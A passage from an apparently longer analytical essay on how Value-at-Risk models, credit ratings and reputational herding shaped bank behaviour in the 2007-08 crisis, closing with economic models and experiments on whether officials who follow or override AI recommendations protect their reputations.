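Basel II extended the use of internal models from trading to lending. Danielsson (2003) described the aim as making a bank's capital a direct function of its riskiness. Approved banks would estimate each borrower's likelihood of default, and the more advanced ones would also estimate the resulting loss. A Committee formula then turned these estimates into a capital requirement meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand. Daníelsson and colleagues doubted that supervisors could check such work, because banks had hired large teams of statisticians and supervisors in poorer countries could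 not match them. But Basel II came too late to explain much of what banks held in 2007, so the 1996 rules matter more here.

### The warnings

Several economists warned that a risk limit that made sense for one bank could be dangerous if every bank used it. Persaud (2000), in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*, argued that closer attention to market risk could make crises worse because investors already tended to herd. Institutional Investor's *Mass in Motion* described how this might begin when a small rise in an asset's volatility sets off alarms at a handful of institutions that own a lot of it, and they start to sell.

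Suppose a bank has the $100 million portfolio described above and caps its one-day VaR at $2.33 million. If volatility doubles to 2 per cent, its VaR doubles too, so it must sell half the portfolio. If 50 banks hold the same portfolio under the same limit, together they must sell $2.5 billion, and none of them can buy. Their sales push the price down and make it more volatile. If volatility reaches 2.5 per cent, each bank can hold only $40 million and must sell another $10 million.

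Daníelsson and colleagues compared Value-at-Risk (VaR) models with weather forecasting. The models assume that banks cannot affect the market risk they measure, just as forecasters cannot affect the rain they predict. But banks act on the models' forecasts, and when many of them sell, they create some of the risk they were trying to avoid.

Normally, a cautious investor who wants to sell can find a bolder one willing to buy. Jón Daníelsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand simulated a market in which both had to obey a VaR limit. The limit mainly restrained the bolder investors, who could no longer buy when others were selling. Prices fell further after a shock and took longer to recover, and the market could collapse under conditions it would have survived without the limit. The simulation shows that VaR rules can cause a crash, though it can't measure how often this happens.

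The historical examples in the 2001 paper have a similar limitation, because they do not show that VaR was to blame. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days, after banks and hedge funds that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to reverse the trade. In the stock market crash of 1987, many institutions were trying to carry out identical hedging strategies, but banks were not yet using VaR. Both examples show that it is dangerous for many investors to hold the same position and have the same plan for getting out of it.

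In this feedback loop, a bank sells to stay within its Value-at-Risk limit, even if its managers believe the asset is cheap. Their information goes unused, as Ben's did, but they are not copying anyone or protecting their reputations. This behavior is closest to spurious herding, which Bikhchandani and Sharma considered efficient, but here each bank's sale makes the other banks' position worse.

Daníelsson and colleagues ended their introduction by urging the Basel Committee to "reconsider before it is too late." They also criticised Basel II's reliance on credit ratings, years before the mortgage securities failed.

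### The models in 2007 and 2008

Before June 2007 the five banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study hardly ever lost more than their VaR, which was on average about twice as large as it needed to be. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on between 2.7 and 4 per cent of trading days at three of the banks, and on 5 and 10 per cent of days at the other two. At that rate, the worst bank would have lost more than its VaR on 25 days in a year of 250 trading days, when it should have expected two or three.

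Over the whole period, however, all but one of the banks had an exception rate statistically indistinguishable from 1 per cent. They had overestimated their risk in calm markets and underestimated it in turbulent ones, so the errors largely cancelled out, and a supervisor who looked only at the average would have thought the models were working.

Part of this failure was avoidable. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a much simpler kind of model that used no data on a bank's positions and estimated volatility from the bank's recent profits and losses. It produced fewer exceptions during the crisis, and they did not cluster, because it responded within days instead of months. But it overreacted to single bad days, and it could not have shown a bank which of its positions were dangerous.

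In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained heavy losses at hedge funds the bank managed by telling the *Financial Times* that it was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. If returns followed a bell curve, one such loss would be expected about once in 10<sup>135</sup> years, and the universe is about 10<sup>10</sup> years old. Kevin Dowd and colleagues, who published this calculation in 2008, concluded that the models were at fault. If the true volatility was ten times the estimate, for example, the loss was only 2.5 standard deviations, which should happen more than once a year.

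The feedback argument may explain why the estimates were so wrong. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) attributes that month's turmoil to funds that ran the same strategies and sold together. A model based on past prices could not have anticipated this if the funds had never all needed to sell at the same time before.

### How UBS lost sight of $50 billion

In April 2008, the Swiss bank UBS reported to its shareholders on the causes of its large losses on American mortgages. According to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank said it had relied too much on VaR and on rating agencies. Its VaR and stress tests used five years of data from a period of "relatively positive growth". The analyst in the earlier two-loan example made the same mistake by estimating defaults from years of rising house prices.

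The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's account and added detail. By mid-2008 UBS had written off $42.8 billion, about half of it on "super senior" CDO tranches, which ranked above even the other AAA tranches of the same CDO. They paid so little interest that investors were reluctant to buy them, so UBS kept those it created and bought more from other banks. It had about $50 billion of them when the crisis began.

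UBS's models took the AAA ratings as an input and treated these tranches as adding nothing to VaR, so the bank left them out of its main internal risk reports. Most departments had no separate limit on how many they could hold. VaR limits therefore did not stop managers from buying more, and people who might have objected could not see how large the position had become.

The reports also left out any position UBS considered hedged. For some tranches, the hedge covered only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses, or $20 million to $40 million on a $1 billion holding. If that holding lost a fifth of its value, UBS would still lose at least $160 million on a position that had never appeared in the totals its senior managers saw.

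Some people at UBS noticed parts of the problem. Its internal auditors told a risk committee that a AAA-rated CDO could deteriorate much more suddenly than other AAA debt, but the investigators found no sign that anyone followed up. The committee did ask for a detailed review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had started. The bank's own researchers gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", though even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. When staff tested harsher assumptions in the risk models, the bank discarded them as unrealistic.

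The regulator found no evidence that UBS's risk managers had knowingly ignored the danger. They and the traders seem to have sincerely believed the bank was safe, and it was still adding to its super senior holdings in the second quarter of 2007. UBS is therefore better evidence of people trusting a shared source too much than of people suppressing doubts to protect themselves.

A bank explaining its losses to shareholders has some reason to blame its models, because that spares particular managers. UBS did not try to establish individual responsibility or say how much each cause had contributed. The Commission thought a combination of weaknesses had mattered. UBS wanted to catch up with its rivals in investment banking, it lent money to its traders unusually cheaply, and it had no firm limit on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007. A lower rating for the tranches or a higher VaR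 might have restrained the traders, but they would still have had reasons to expand.

In May 2008 UBS removed American mortgages from its VaR calculation. Risk.net's *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* quotes the bank's explanation that VaR was neither an adequate measure of such illiquid positions "nor an appropriate risk control tool". UBS had lost more than its VaR on 11 days in the first quarter. Before the change, its ten-day VaR was 665 million Swiss francs, which the square-root rule scales to about 1.7 billion over a quarter. UBS's net loss for the first quarter was 11.5 billion. The two figures do not cover exactly the same business, but that cannot explain such a large gap.

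The Financial Services Authority criticised reliance on mathematics for similar reasons in *The Turner Review*. Models based on short histories had made risk look low just as it was building up, and they had become too complicated for boards to question easily. Their reassuring results had also led people to disregard simpler warning signs, such as rapid growth in lending and banks' balance sheets. UBS is an example, as its senior managers had been discussing the growth of its balance sheet since 2005.

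### Did the models make banks act alike?

The best-known evidence against the feedback argument comes from an earlier crisis, the turmoil that followed Russia's default in August 1998. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, obtained confidential daily figures from six large American banks for January 1998 to March 2000. If VaR limits were forcing banks to act together, the banks' trading results should have moved together during the crisis, and so should their VaRs.

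Berkowitz and O'Brien found that different banks' daily trading results were only weakly correlated. The correlations were generally below 0.2, even between August and October 1998. They roughly doubled when results were measured over five days but were still modest, so daily figures may hide some of the similarity. The banks' VaRs were as likely to move in opposite directions as in the same direction.

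The VaRs were also conservative. Only one of the six banks had more than three exceptions, although an accurate model would have produced about five in 500 days. One reason is that the banks' trading results included fees, which made losses smaller, while their VaRs left fees out. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggested that another reason is that supervisors penalised banks for too many exceptions but not for too few. A bank with a conservative VaR had to hold more capital than the rules were meant to require, which should have made the system safer. But almost all the exceptions came in those three months of 1998, and some were very large. At one bank, the average exception exceeded VaR by more than three times the bank's average VaR.

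During those months, the VaRs of the banks that had exceptions were between 20 per cent lower and 30 per cent higher than in the three months before. These figures alone don't prove that the banks weren't selling, because a bank that halves its position when volatility doubles will keep its VaR constant, as in the feedback argument. But its daily profits and losses would then stay about the same size, and at most of these banks they became much larger. It seems more likely that their models were slow to reflect the rise in volatility, in which case VaR limits would not have forced them to sell much.

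In 2007 and 2008, by contrast, banks' VaRs did rise together, and O'Brien and Szerszen found much higher correlations between them than before the crisis. Yet the VaRs rose over months, not in response to each day's market movements, and O'Brien and Szerszen doubted that such a slow adjustment could have produced the violent feedback that the theory describes. Models that measured risk badly may therefore have been less dangerous in one respect, because more responsive models would have made banks sell sooner and closer to the same time.

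The models also differed. Daníelsson and colleagues reported that common methods could give VaRs that differed by a factor of five, and *Model Risk of Risk Models* notes that economists have known about such differences since the field began. Jón Daníelsson reports on his blog, Models and Risk, that the disagreement is greatest when markets are in turmoil. Two banks with the same assets and the same limit could therefore have to sell at different times. The 1996 amendment imposed a common type of calculation, which creates less uniformity than a rating that is the same for every investor.

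Identical models would not make banks trade alike if the banks held different assets. For example, a rise in the yen's volatility does not force a bank that owns only American shares to sell. This may be why the six banks' results were so weakly correlated in 1998. By 2007 several large banks had built up similar holdings of mortgage securities, so the earlier evidence is a poor guide to the financial crisis.

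VaR probably helped them build up those holdings. The feedback loop also works in reverse. If volatility falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent, a bank can double its $100 million portfolio without exceeding its limit, and so can every other bank. Assets that add little to VaR are even more attractive, because they use almost none of the limit and require very little capital. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission observed that the CDO business depended on UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup being willing to keep super senior tranches. It also thought that almost all other banks and the supervisors had misjudged the same risks.

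But not all of them acted on that misjudgement. Some of UBS's competitors began reducing their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006, although they too had VaR models and could read the same ratings. Most of UBS's competitors lost far less than it did. VaR and the ratings made it easy for a bank to buy up these securities without noticing the danger, but its managers still decided how many to buy.

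The evidence that models synchronised behaviour is therefore stronger for the years of buying than for the months of selling. During the boom, many banks overlooked the same risk because their models left it out. Danielsson's 2026 slides describe a similar danger if banks and their supervisors use the same few AI models. A supervisor would then miss whatever the banks had missed, and might treat their matching reports as confirmation that nothing was wrong. UBS's risk controllers had a similar problem in 2007, because they checked the traders' work with models that relied on the same AAA ratings.

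## Did people rely on ratings and models to avoid blame, and were they spared it?

After the crash, bankers and officials often cited the ratings when explaining what had gone wrong. Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup until November 2007, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a warning about the bank's $40 billion of top-rated mortgage securities would not have been useful to him, because the chance of a loss had seemed tiny and the bank had $2 trillion of assets. In March 2008 a working group of American financial regulators listed flawed ratings among the main causes of the turmoil, although it also listed regulators' own policies on capital and disclosure.

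Such statements suggest that people expected an inquiry to accept a rating as an excuse. They are poor evidence of why anyone bought the securities, because someone who trusted the rating and someone who only wanted an excuse would say much the same thing afterwards. The blame explanation requires that some buyers doubted the securities but bought them anyway, because they expected the rating and the fact that others were buying too to protect them from blame if the securities failed.

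### Did buyers want generous ratings?

The think tank Demos portrayed the buyers as victims, writing that the ratings had "seduced" institutional investors around the world into buying risky securities. At her Senate confirmation hearing in January 2009, Mary Schapiro, the incoming head of the SEC, said that the practice of issuers paying for ratings was central to the agencies' conflict of interest.

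Charles Calomiris thinks fund managers encouraged the rating agencies to use models that ignored or underestimated important risks. Harold Cole and Thomas Cooley argue, in research summarised by NYU Stern, that some sophisticated investors were happy to see high ratings on risky securities because they wanted to take more risk than regulations allowed.

Investors also had a reason to resist downgrades. In *Ratings Reform* (2011), John Coffee counts this as a serious conflict of interest, alongside issuers' wish for high ratings. Raymond McDaniel, Moody's chief executive, told his board in 2007 that ratings quality had "surprisingly few friends", since issuers wanted high ratings and investors didn't want downgrades.

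But a buyer can welcome a generous rating without fearing blame. If her bonus depends on the interest her fund earns, she gains from the rating even if nobody would blame her for a loss. If a rule would otherwise forbid her to buy a bond she considers safe, the rating lets her buy it. Calomiris's argument supports the blame explanation only if she thought the bond was worse than its rating and would not have bought it without the rating to point to.

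### What securitisation managers did with their own money

People don't have to justify their own house to an employer, so their home purchases are a clue to what they believed. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used public property records to follow 400 people who worked in mortgage securitisation, chosen mostly at random from the registration list for the industry's largest conference in early 2006. Most were middle managers, such as vice presidents and managing directors, who bought, sold and priced mortgage securities. The researchers compared them with 400 analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

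If the securitisation managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes during the boom, or at least avoided buying more. The table shows how often each group bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one, per 100 homeowners per year.

| Year | Securitisation managers | Company analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

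After adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the managers made 6.8 more such purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts in 2005. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference between the managers and the lawyers could be. The managers didn't sell early either. In 2005 they sold 2.4 homes per 100 owners without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. Over the decade, their property investments did significantly worse than those of the other groups. People on the selling side did particularly badly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they knew their products were bad.

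The managers may have had more money to spend. Among managers who bought homes, average income was $92,000, or 37 per cent, higher in the boom than in the years before it, while the analysts' rose by 16 per cent. Comparing managers and analysts at the same 19 firms removes some of this difference. The gap in home purchases is then small enough to be chance in 2004 and 2005, but it remains large in the two years before and the two years after. But a manager who expected a housing crash should also have expected her bonuses to stop. The managers showed little sign of buying more cautiously relative to their incomes, and they were quick to sell these homes between 2007 and 2009, which suggests they had expected their high pay to last.

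This is the best evidence that many people in the business believed in the housing market. If they did, they had no private signal against it to suppress, and reputational herding cannot explain their decisions. But the study measures beliefs about house prices in general. A manager could have expected her own house to hold its value while suspecting that a particular CDO did not deserve its AAA rating. Emails disclosed in later lawsuits show that some people who issued mortgage securities considered them garbage. However, these people made money by selling the securities, so they had a reason to continue that had nothing to do with herding.

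Property records also cannot show where a belief came from. Someone who earns a large bonus from mortgages may find it easy to believe that mortgages are safe. Cheng and colleagues accept that bad incentives could have distorted beliefs in this way, and their tests would not detect it.

### What bank chiefs lost

Another common explanation is that executives took reckless risks because they were paid for short-term profits and would keep the money after the losses arrived. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested this on almost 100 American banks. At the end of 2006 the typical chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times that year's pay.

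More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no sales of shares in 2007 or 2008, and a search of the records found none who had hedged. On average they lost $31.5 million on their shares, about half of what those shares had been worth. The median loss was $5.1 million, because a few very large holdings raised the average. Banks whose chief executives had more money tied to the share price did worse in the crisis, but banks that paid larger cash bonuses or more options did not. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think these executives took risks that they mistakenly believed would benefit shareholders.

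An executive could lose heavily on paper and still come out ahead. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took about $1.4 billion out of the firm in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. Executives who had already taken out a fortune could gamble with the rest and stay rich. But anyone who expected the crash would have sold much more than these chief executives did, so their losses are evidence that they didn't foresee it, though they may still have been reckless.

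Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that if the stock market was judging banks by their short-term growth, chief executives might have expanded in subprime securities because they expected to be fired otherwise. They would then resemble the manager who launches the product investors already favour. Prince made the best-known remark of this kind in July 2007, when he told the *Financial Times* that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for corporate takeovers, so the remark is not evidence about why Citigroup held mortgage securities. It does show that he felt pressure to keep up with other banks, and it suggests that he knew the boom would end.

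### Rescues for banks that fail together

Banks may also make the same investments so that, if they fail, they fail together and the government is more likely to rescue them. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer make this argument in *Too Many to Fail* (2007). Healthy banks can buy a single failed bank, but if many fail at once, few buyers are left, and a rescue may cost the government less than letting them all close.

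Suppose two banks each make an investment that has a 10 per cent chance of ruining the bank. Failure costs a bank's owners $100 million, but if both banks fail, the government steps in and halves the loss. If the investments are independent, each bank has a 9 per cent chance of failing alone and a 1 per cent chance of failing with the other, so its owners' expected loss is $9.5 million. If both banks make the same investment, they always fail together, which cuts the expected loss for each bank's owners by $4.5 million, to $5 million, although the investment is no safer.

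Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole reached a similar result in *Collective Moral Hazard* (2012) for banks that fund long-term assets with short-term debt. When enough banks do this, the central bank has little choice but to lower interest rates in a crisis. It can't easily limit the lower rates to prudent banks, so a cautious bank gives up profits during the boom and gains little afterwards.

Rescues and shared blame both make it better to fail with others than alone. But a rescue protects the bank's creditors and perhaps its owners, while shared blame protects the reputation of the person who made the decision. The rescue argument does not require anyone to misjudge the investment or hide a doubt about it, and it does not depend on the evaluator's opinion of the manager.

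The results on chief executives fit this argument fairly well, because a government guarantee makes risk more attractive to shareholders, and a chief executive who worked hard for them might take more of it. The results fit an honest mistake equally well. Of the 98 banks that Fahlenbrach and Stulz started with, 54 received money from the government's rescue programme, but the incentives of their chief executives had not been detectably different from those at the other banks. The prospect of rescue also can't explain why small investors who had no such prospect, including local councils in Australia, bought securities with inflated ratings.

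Lower capital requirements better explain why banks preferred AAA securities to the underlying loans. But saving capital alone would not have led a bank to buy a security it expected to fail. If 1.6 per cent of the investment was the bank's own money, as in the earlier example, a loss of 2 per cent would more than wipe out that money. The lower requirement was attractive to a bank that trusted the rating or expected somebody else to bear the losses, so this explanation depends on one of the others.

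Many people close to the mortgage market believed in it, and most bank chiefs did not expect the crash. Rules and pay made highly rated securities attractive even to buyers who gave no thought to blame. It is reasonable to think that some buyers also valued ratings for making purchases easier to defend. But these studies don't show how many buyers suppressed doubts, because they contain almost no record of what buyers privately expected of a security before buying it. Blame avoidance could have been common among pension fund managers, for instance, even if it was rare among the people whose houses and shares researchers have traced.

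### Who lost their posts?

The leaders of Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and UBS, which had kept many super senior tranches, lost their jobs despite the tranches' AAA ratings. Stanley O'Neal left Merrill Lynch in October 2007, Prince left Citigroup days later, and Marcel Ospel, the chairman of UBS, announced his departure in April 2008. But O'Neal left with shares, options and retirement benefits worth about $160 million.

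These departures are weak evidence against Keynes, because the three men had not failed in the conventional way, alongside their peers. Their banks had lost far more than most rivals, and the men left months before the general collapse of September 2008. A board could reasonably ask why other banks with access to the same ratings had bought less.

Employees lower down were punished much less. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Do labor markets discipline?*, compared people who had worked on mortgage securities with similar employees elsewhere in the same banks. Senior mortgage bankers were about as likely as these colleagues to keep their jobs, be promoted and find work at other firms. Even those who had signed deals with high losses, misreported loans or later lawsuits suffered no measurable harm to their careers.

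This could be because employers treated the crash as a common misfortune, or because they never regarded these deals as failures. A banker who sold a bad security at a good price made money for the bank, and the buyer took the loss. To show that making the same mistake as others protected these bankers, a researcher would need to compare them with bankers who made equally costly mistakes alone. Pay is also a separate question, because a banker could keep her title but lose most of her bonus.

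### Regulators and rating agencies

Legislators punished some of the institutions that had supervised the banks. In 2010 Congress voted to abolish the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen two of the largest lenders to fail, Washington Mutual and IndyMac. Britain broke up the Financial Services Authority in 2013. But the Federal Reserve, which had also missed the danger, gained powers, and its chairman, Ben Bernanke, won a second term. Timothy Geithner, who had headed the New York Fed when it supervised Citigroup, became Treasury secretary in 2009. Critics of the two abolished agencies mostly complained of weak supervision. Bank capital rules had required supervisors to accept the ratings, but whether a regulator had been right to trust them does not seem to have affected its survival.

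S&P tried a defence much like sharing the blame. White describes how the US government sued it for fraud in February 2013 over its ratings of mortgage-related securities between 2004 and 2007. S&P replied that it had looked at the same data as everyone else, including government officials who had thought the subprime problem was contained, and that another agency had given the same rating to every CDO in the complaint. But the government was accusing S&P of lying about its independence, and another agency's agreement doesn't rebut that charge. The judge let the case go ahead.

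S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion, paid to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's settled similar claims in 2017 for $864 million. White puts 2012 operating profit at $850 million for S&P's ratings business and $1.1 billion for Moody's. At those rates, S&P's settlement equaled about 19 months of profit and Moody's a little over nine.

The agencies kept their position. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, called the big agencies "hugely profitable" and thought litigation had failed to hold them to account, partly because they continued to argue that ratings are protected speech. The SEC's inspectors found new failures every year, but their reports did not identify which large agency was responsible, so readers could not tell which one to blame and none of their reputations suffered.

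### When a court accepted reliance on a rating

An Australian case tested more directly whether it was reasonable to rely on a rating. In 2006 thirteen local councils in New South Wales bought notes that the Dutch bank ABN AMRO had designed and S&P had rated AAA. The notes were a complicated bet on the creditworthiness of large companies, and the councils lost more than 90 per cent of the roughly A$16 million they had invested. They sued ABN AMRO, S&P and Local Government Financial Services, which had sold them the notes.

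The councils won in 2012, and in *ABN AMRO Bank v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014) an appeal court upheld the main findings. The judges held that no reasonable agency could have rated the notes AAA. They also held that S&P owed the councils a duty of care even though it had no contract with them, and that it could not avoid liability by arguing that they should have investigated for themselves. The councils had relied on the rating because they were unable to investigate. In *Quinn v. McGraw-Hill*, by contrast, the American court had found an investor's reliance on a rating unreasonable.

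But the seller, Local Government Financial Services, had also trusted the rating, and that did not excuse it for recommending an unsuitable product to clients who depended on its advice. The trial judge divided the liability equally between the bank, the agency and the seller. The court rejected the defendants' argument that the councils' own carelessness had contributed to their losses. But it was deciding who should pay for those losses, so the case doesn't show that the councils' voters would have been as forgiving of the officials who bought the notes.

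### What happened to those who stood apart

Michael Burry, who ran a small Californian hedge fund, studied individual mortgage securities and began betting against them in 2005. Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* (2010) describes how the bets lost money while prices held up, and how Burry's investors became angry and tried to withdraw. He stopped them from taking all their money out. The bets made very large profits in 2007, but by then he had fallen out with many of his investors, and he closed the fund the next year. Burry fits Keynes's description of the unconventional investor almost exactly, including the claim that success only confirms people's belief that he is rash. But John Paulson, who made a similar bet on a much larger scale, became rich and famous for it.

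Employees had less control over how long they could hold out. Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter at Citigroup, began warning in 2006 that most of the mortgages his division was buying did not meet the bank's standards, and in November 2007 he wrote to its most senior executives. He told the Commission that the bank then took away most of his responsibilities. The crash proved him right, but he did not get his old job back, and he left the bank.

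Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned a conference of central bankers in August 2005 that financial innovation might have made the world riskier. He argued in part that investment managers herd because it insures them against doing worse than their peers. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, dismissed the premise as "slightly Luddite". Rajan's career didn't suffer, and in 2013 he became governor of India's central bank. Brooksley Born faced stronger opposition when, as head of the American derivatives regulator, she proposed in 1998 to examine the unregulated part of the derivatives market. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC publicly opposed her, Congress blocked her from acting, and she left office the following year. In 2009 Congress's leaders appointed her to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

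These stories are well known because the dissenters turned out to be right. Investors who bet against American housing in 2003 would have lost money for years, and few books were written about those who gave up or whose clients left. The famous cases therefore probably make dissent look more rewarding than it was. Burry's investors and Bowen's superiors had to judge the two men before the crash, when almost everyone else appeared to be right.

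## Does following an AI protect an official's reputation?

A fund manager who lost money on an AAA security could tell her clients that the security had met their own standard. An official who follows mistaken advice from an AI could try a similar defence, but people might wonder why they need her if a machine makes her decisions. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows that fear of seeming unnecessary can lead rational people to override advice they know is better than their own judgement.

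### Overriding an algorithm to look skilled

In Weitzner's model, a worker forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will happen. Suppose skilled workers are right 80 per cent of the time, unskilled workers 60 per cent and the firm's algorithm 70 per cent. Half the workers are skilled. Each worker knows whether he is skilled, but his manager does not. Both see the algorithm's answer and later learn the outcome. Like Anna and Ben, the worker cares only about his reputation.

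The firm would get the most accurate forecasts, right 75 per cent of the time, if skilled workers acted on their own signals and unskilled workers copied the algorithm. But then only skilled workers would override the algorithm, so an override would prove that a worker was skilled. An unskilled worker could raise his reputation from 0.5 to 1 just by contradicting the algorithm, even if he turned out to be wrong. The same problem would arise if only one worker in ten were skilled.

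Unskilled workers therefore override the algorithm too, until doing so no longer improves their reputations. With these numbers, they are right in only 39 per cent of their disagreements with the algorithm, but they override it in 89 per cent of them. Forecasts are right 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for either the algorithm or the workers alone. In an example of Weitzner's with accuracies of 55, 60 and 62 per cent, workers who can see the algorithm's answer are right 58.5 per cent of the time, less often than the algorithm alone.

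A more accurate algorithm reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the algorithm in the first example were right 79 per cent of the time, almost as often as a skilled worker, unskilled workers would still override it in 77 per cent of disagreements.

The table shows the worker's reputation afterwards when the algorithm is right 70 per cent of the time.

| | Followed the algorithm | Overrode it |
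|---|---|---|
| Forecast was right | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Forecast was wrong | 0.30 | 0.36 |

In the example of Anna and Ben, being wrong together harmed Ben's reputation much less than being wrong alone, but here being wrong with the algorithm does slightly more harm than being wrong alone. When the algorithm is wrong, four skilled workers in five override it, so a worker who followed it is probably unskilled. Overriding is still risky for an unskilled worker because he is more likely to be wrong, so he sometimes follows the algorithm.

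### Why the two models disagree

Weitzner's workers know how good they are, while Scharfstein and Stein's managers do not. Suppose Weitzner's workers didn't know either, and that the algorithm is right 75 per cent of the time and their own signals 70 per cent of the time on average. A worker who disagrees with the algorithm then has only a 44 per cent chance of being right. If his manager takes his forecast at face value, his reputation averages 0.47 when he follows the algorithm and 0.44 when he overrides it, so he follows it. A newly appointed official may be more like this worker, and one with twenty years' experience may be more like Weitzner's.

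It also matters whether the evaluator sees the algorithm's advice. If only the worker sees it, the manager can judge him only by his accuracy. Unskilled workers then have a clear incentive to copy the algorithm, and forecasts are right 75 per cent of the time. Weitzner doubts that firms could keep the advice private, because the people who maintain the algorithm need to check its output, and managers would be tempted to look. A public agency may need a record of the advice in case someone appeals.

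Private advice doesn't protect an official's reputation either, since she can't share the blame with a source nobody knows she used. She might reveal the source only after a failure and take the credit herself when things go well, but evaluators who expected this would stop giving her full credit for her successes.

Weitzner also assumes that some people are better than the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied American bail courts, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent may have done at least as well, which is enough for an override to suggest skill.

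### If evaluators think the AI is better than everyone

Weitzner does not analyse an algorithm that is better than every worker, so its effect on reputations has to be inferred. Suppose an AI is right 85 per cent of the time, and officials are still right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. When a skilled official disagrees with the AI, she has a 41 per cent chance of being right. An unskilled official has only a 21 per cent chance, so both would make better decisions by following the AI.

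Overriding the AI could still improve officials' reputations, because skilled officials are more likely to be right when they override it, so a successful override suggests skill. In one solution to Weitzner's equations, skilled officials always act on their own signals and unskilled officials override the AI in 69 per cent of disagreements. Decisions are then right only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent if officials always copied the AI.

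But it is hard to see why an employer would keep rewarding overrides. Skilled forecasters were valuable because they improved on the algorithm, and now nobody does. The employer would do better to look for people who know when to leave the AI's answer alone. If evaluators start to treat an override as a failure to recognise one's own limits, everyone will follow the AI, and evaluators will learn nothing about anyone's ability from it. An official who follows a mistaken recommendation will keep her reputation of 0.5, while one who overrides will have to explain herself before anybody knows whether she or the AI was right.

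This is close to what Keynes described. It would be hardest on an official who has good private information about an unusual case, because evaluators who think nobody beats the AI on average may not believe that she can beat it this time.

### Does it help to be wrong with everyone else?

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, agreement suggests skill because smart managers make the same mistakes as one another and dumb managers do not. Officials who follow the same AI make the same mistakes whether or not they are skilled, so their agreement shows only that they used the same AI.

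In a hypothetical case, 100 skilled and 100 unskilled officials face the same question, and the AI that is right 70 per cent of the time gives them all the same wrong answer. The unskilled officials follow the AI, while the skilled ones act on their own signals and 80 of them get the answer right. The other 120 officials are all wrong, and only 20 of them are skilled, so their reputations fall from 0.5 to 0.17 even though they are the majority.

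If all 200 officials always follow the AI, by contrast, they will all be wrong and will all keep their reputations of 0.5, because the evaluator has learned only about the AI. The reputation of whoever chose the AI for the whole office may still suffer, because that decision was her own.

Scharfstein and Stein's logic would apply again if the AI tended to make the same mistakes as skilled officials. This could happen because, as Weitzner notes, developers often train algorithms on experts' assessments. In the extreme case, the AI always gives the same answer as a skilled official, right or wrong, while unskilled officials are independently right 60 per cent of the time. If the evaluator believes that everyone is using their own judgement, an official's reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.71 when she makes the same mistake as the AI, because that mistake is a sign of skill. Her reputation falls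 to zero if she is wrong when the AI is right. Unskilled officials would then want to copy the AI, and once the evaluator realised this, agreeing with it would no longer be a sign of skill.

### How people behave when others can see them using AI

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) tested whether people use AI less when someone is watching, even if that person has no power over them. Each of 220 Americans sorted 50 blurred pictures into categories such as "bear" or "bicycle". For each picture, they gave their own answer, saw the recommendation of an AI they knew was right 85 per cent of the time, and could then change their answer. They earned a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen picture was right, and joined a short video call to learn the result. Almog told half of them that the person on the call would also compare their use of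 the AI with the average.

People who expected this comparison switched to the AI's answer in 72 per cent of the rounds where it differed from their own, compared with 79 per cent for the others. Their final answers were right 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80.9 per cent for the others. Almog estimates that the answers they kept instead of switching were right only about a quarter of the time. The whole effect came from participants who were not white, but Almog describes this breakdown by ethnicity as exploratory, and the groups were small.

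The experiment gives some reason to doubt that people will feel safe following an AI once everyone knows it is better. Participants' first answers were right only 47 per cent of the time, yet some still didn't want to be seen relying on an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time. Their reluctance may have been reasonable, because Almog had warned them that the AI sometimes missed pictures that looked easy to a person. The effect was also small. Even participants who expected a comparison accepted the AI's answer in most disagreements, whereas the unskilled workers in Weitzner's example rejected it in most. One likely reason is that the participants earned money for being right, while Weitzner's workers care only about reputation.

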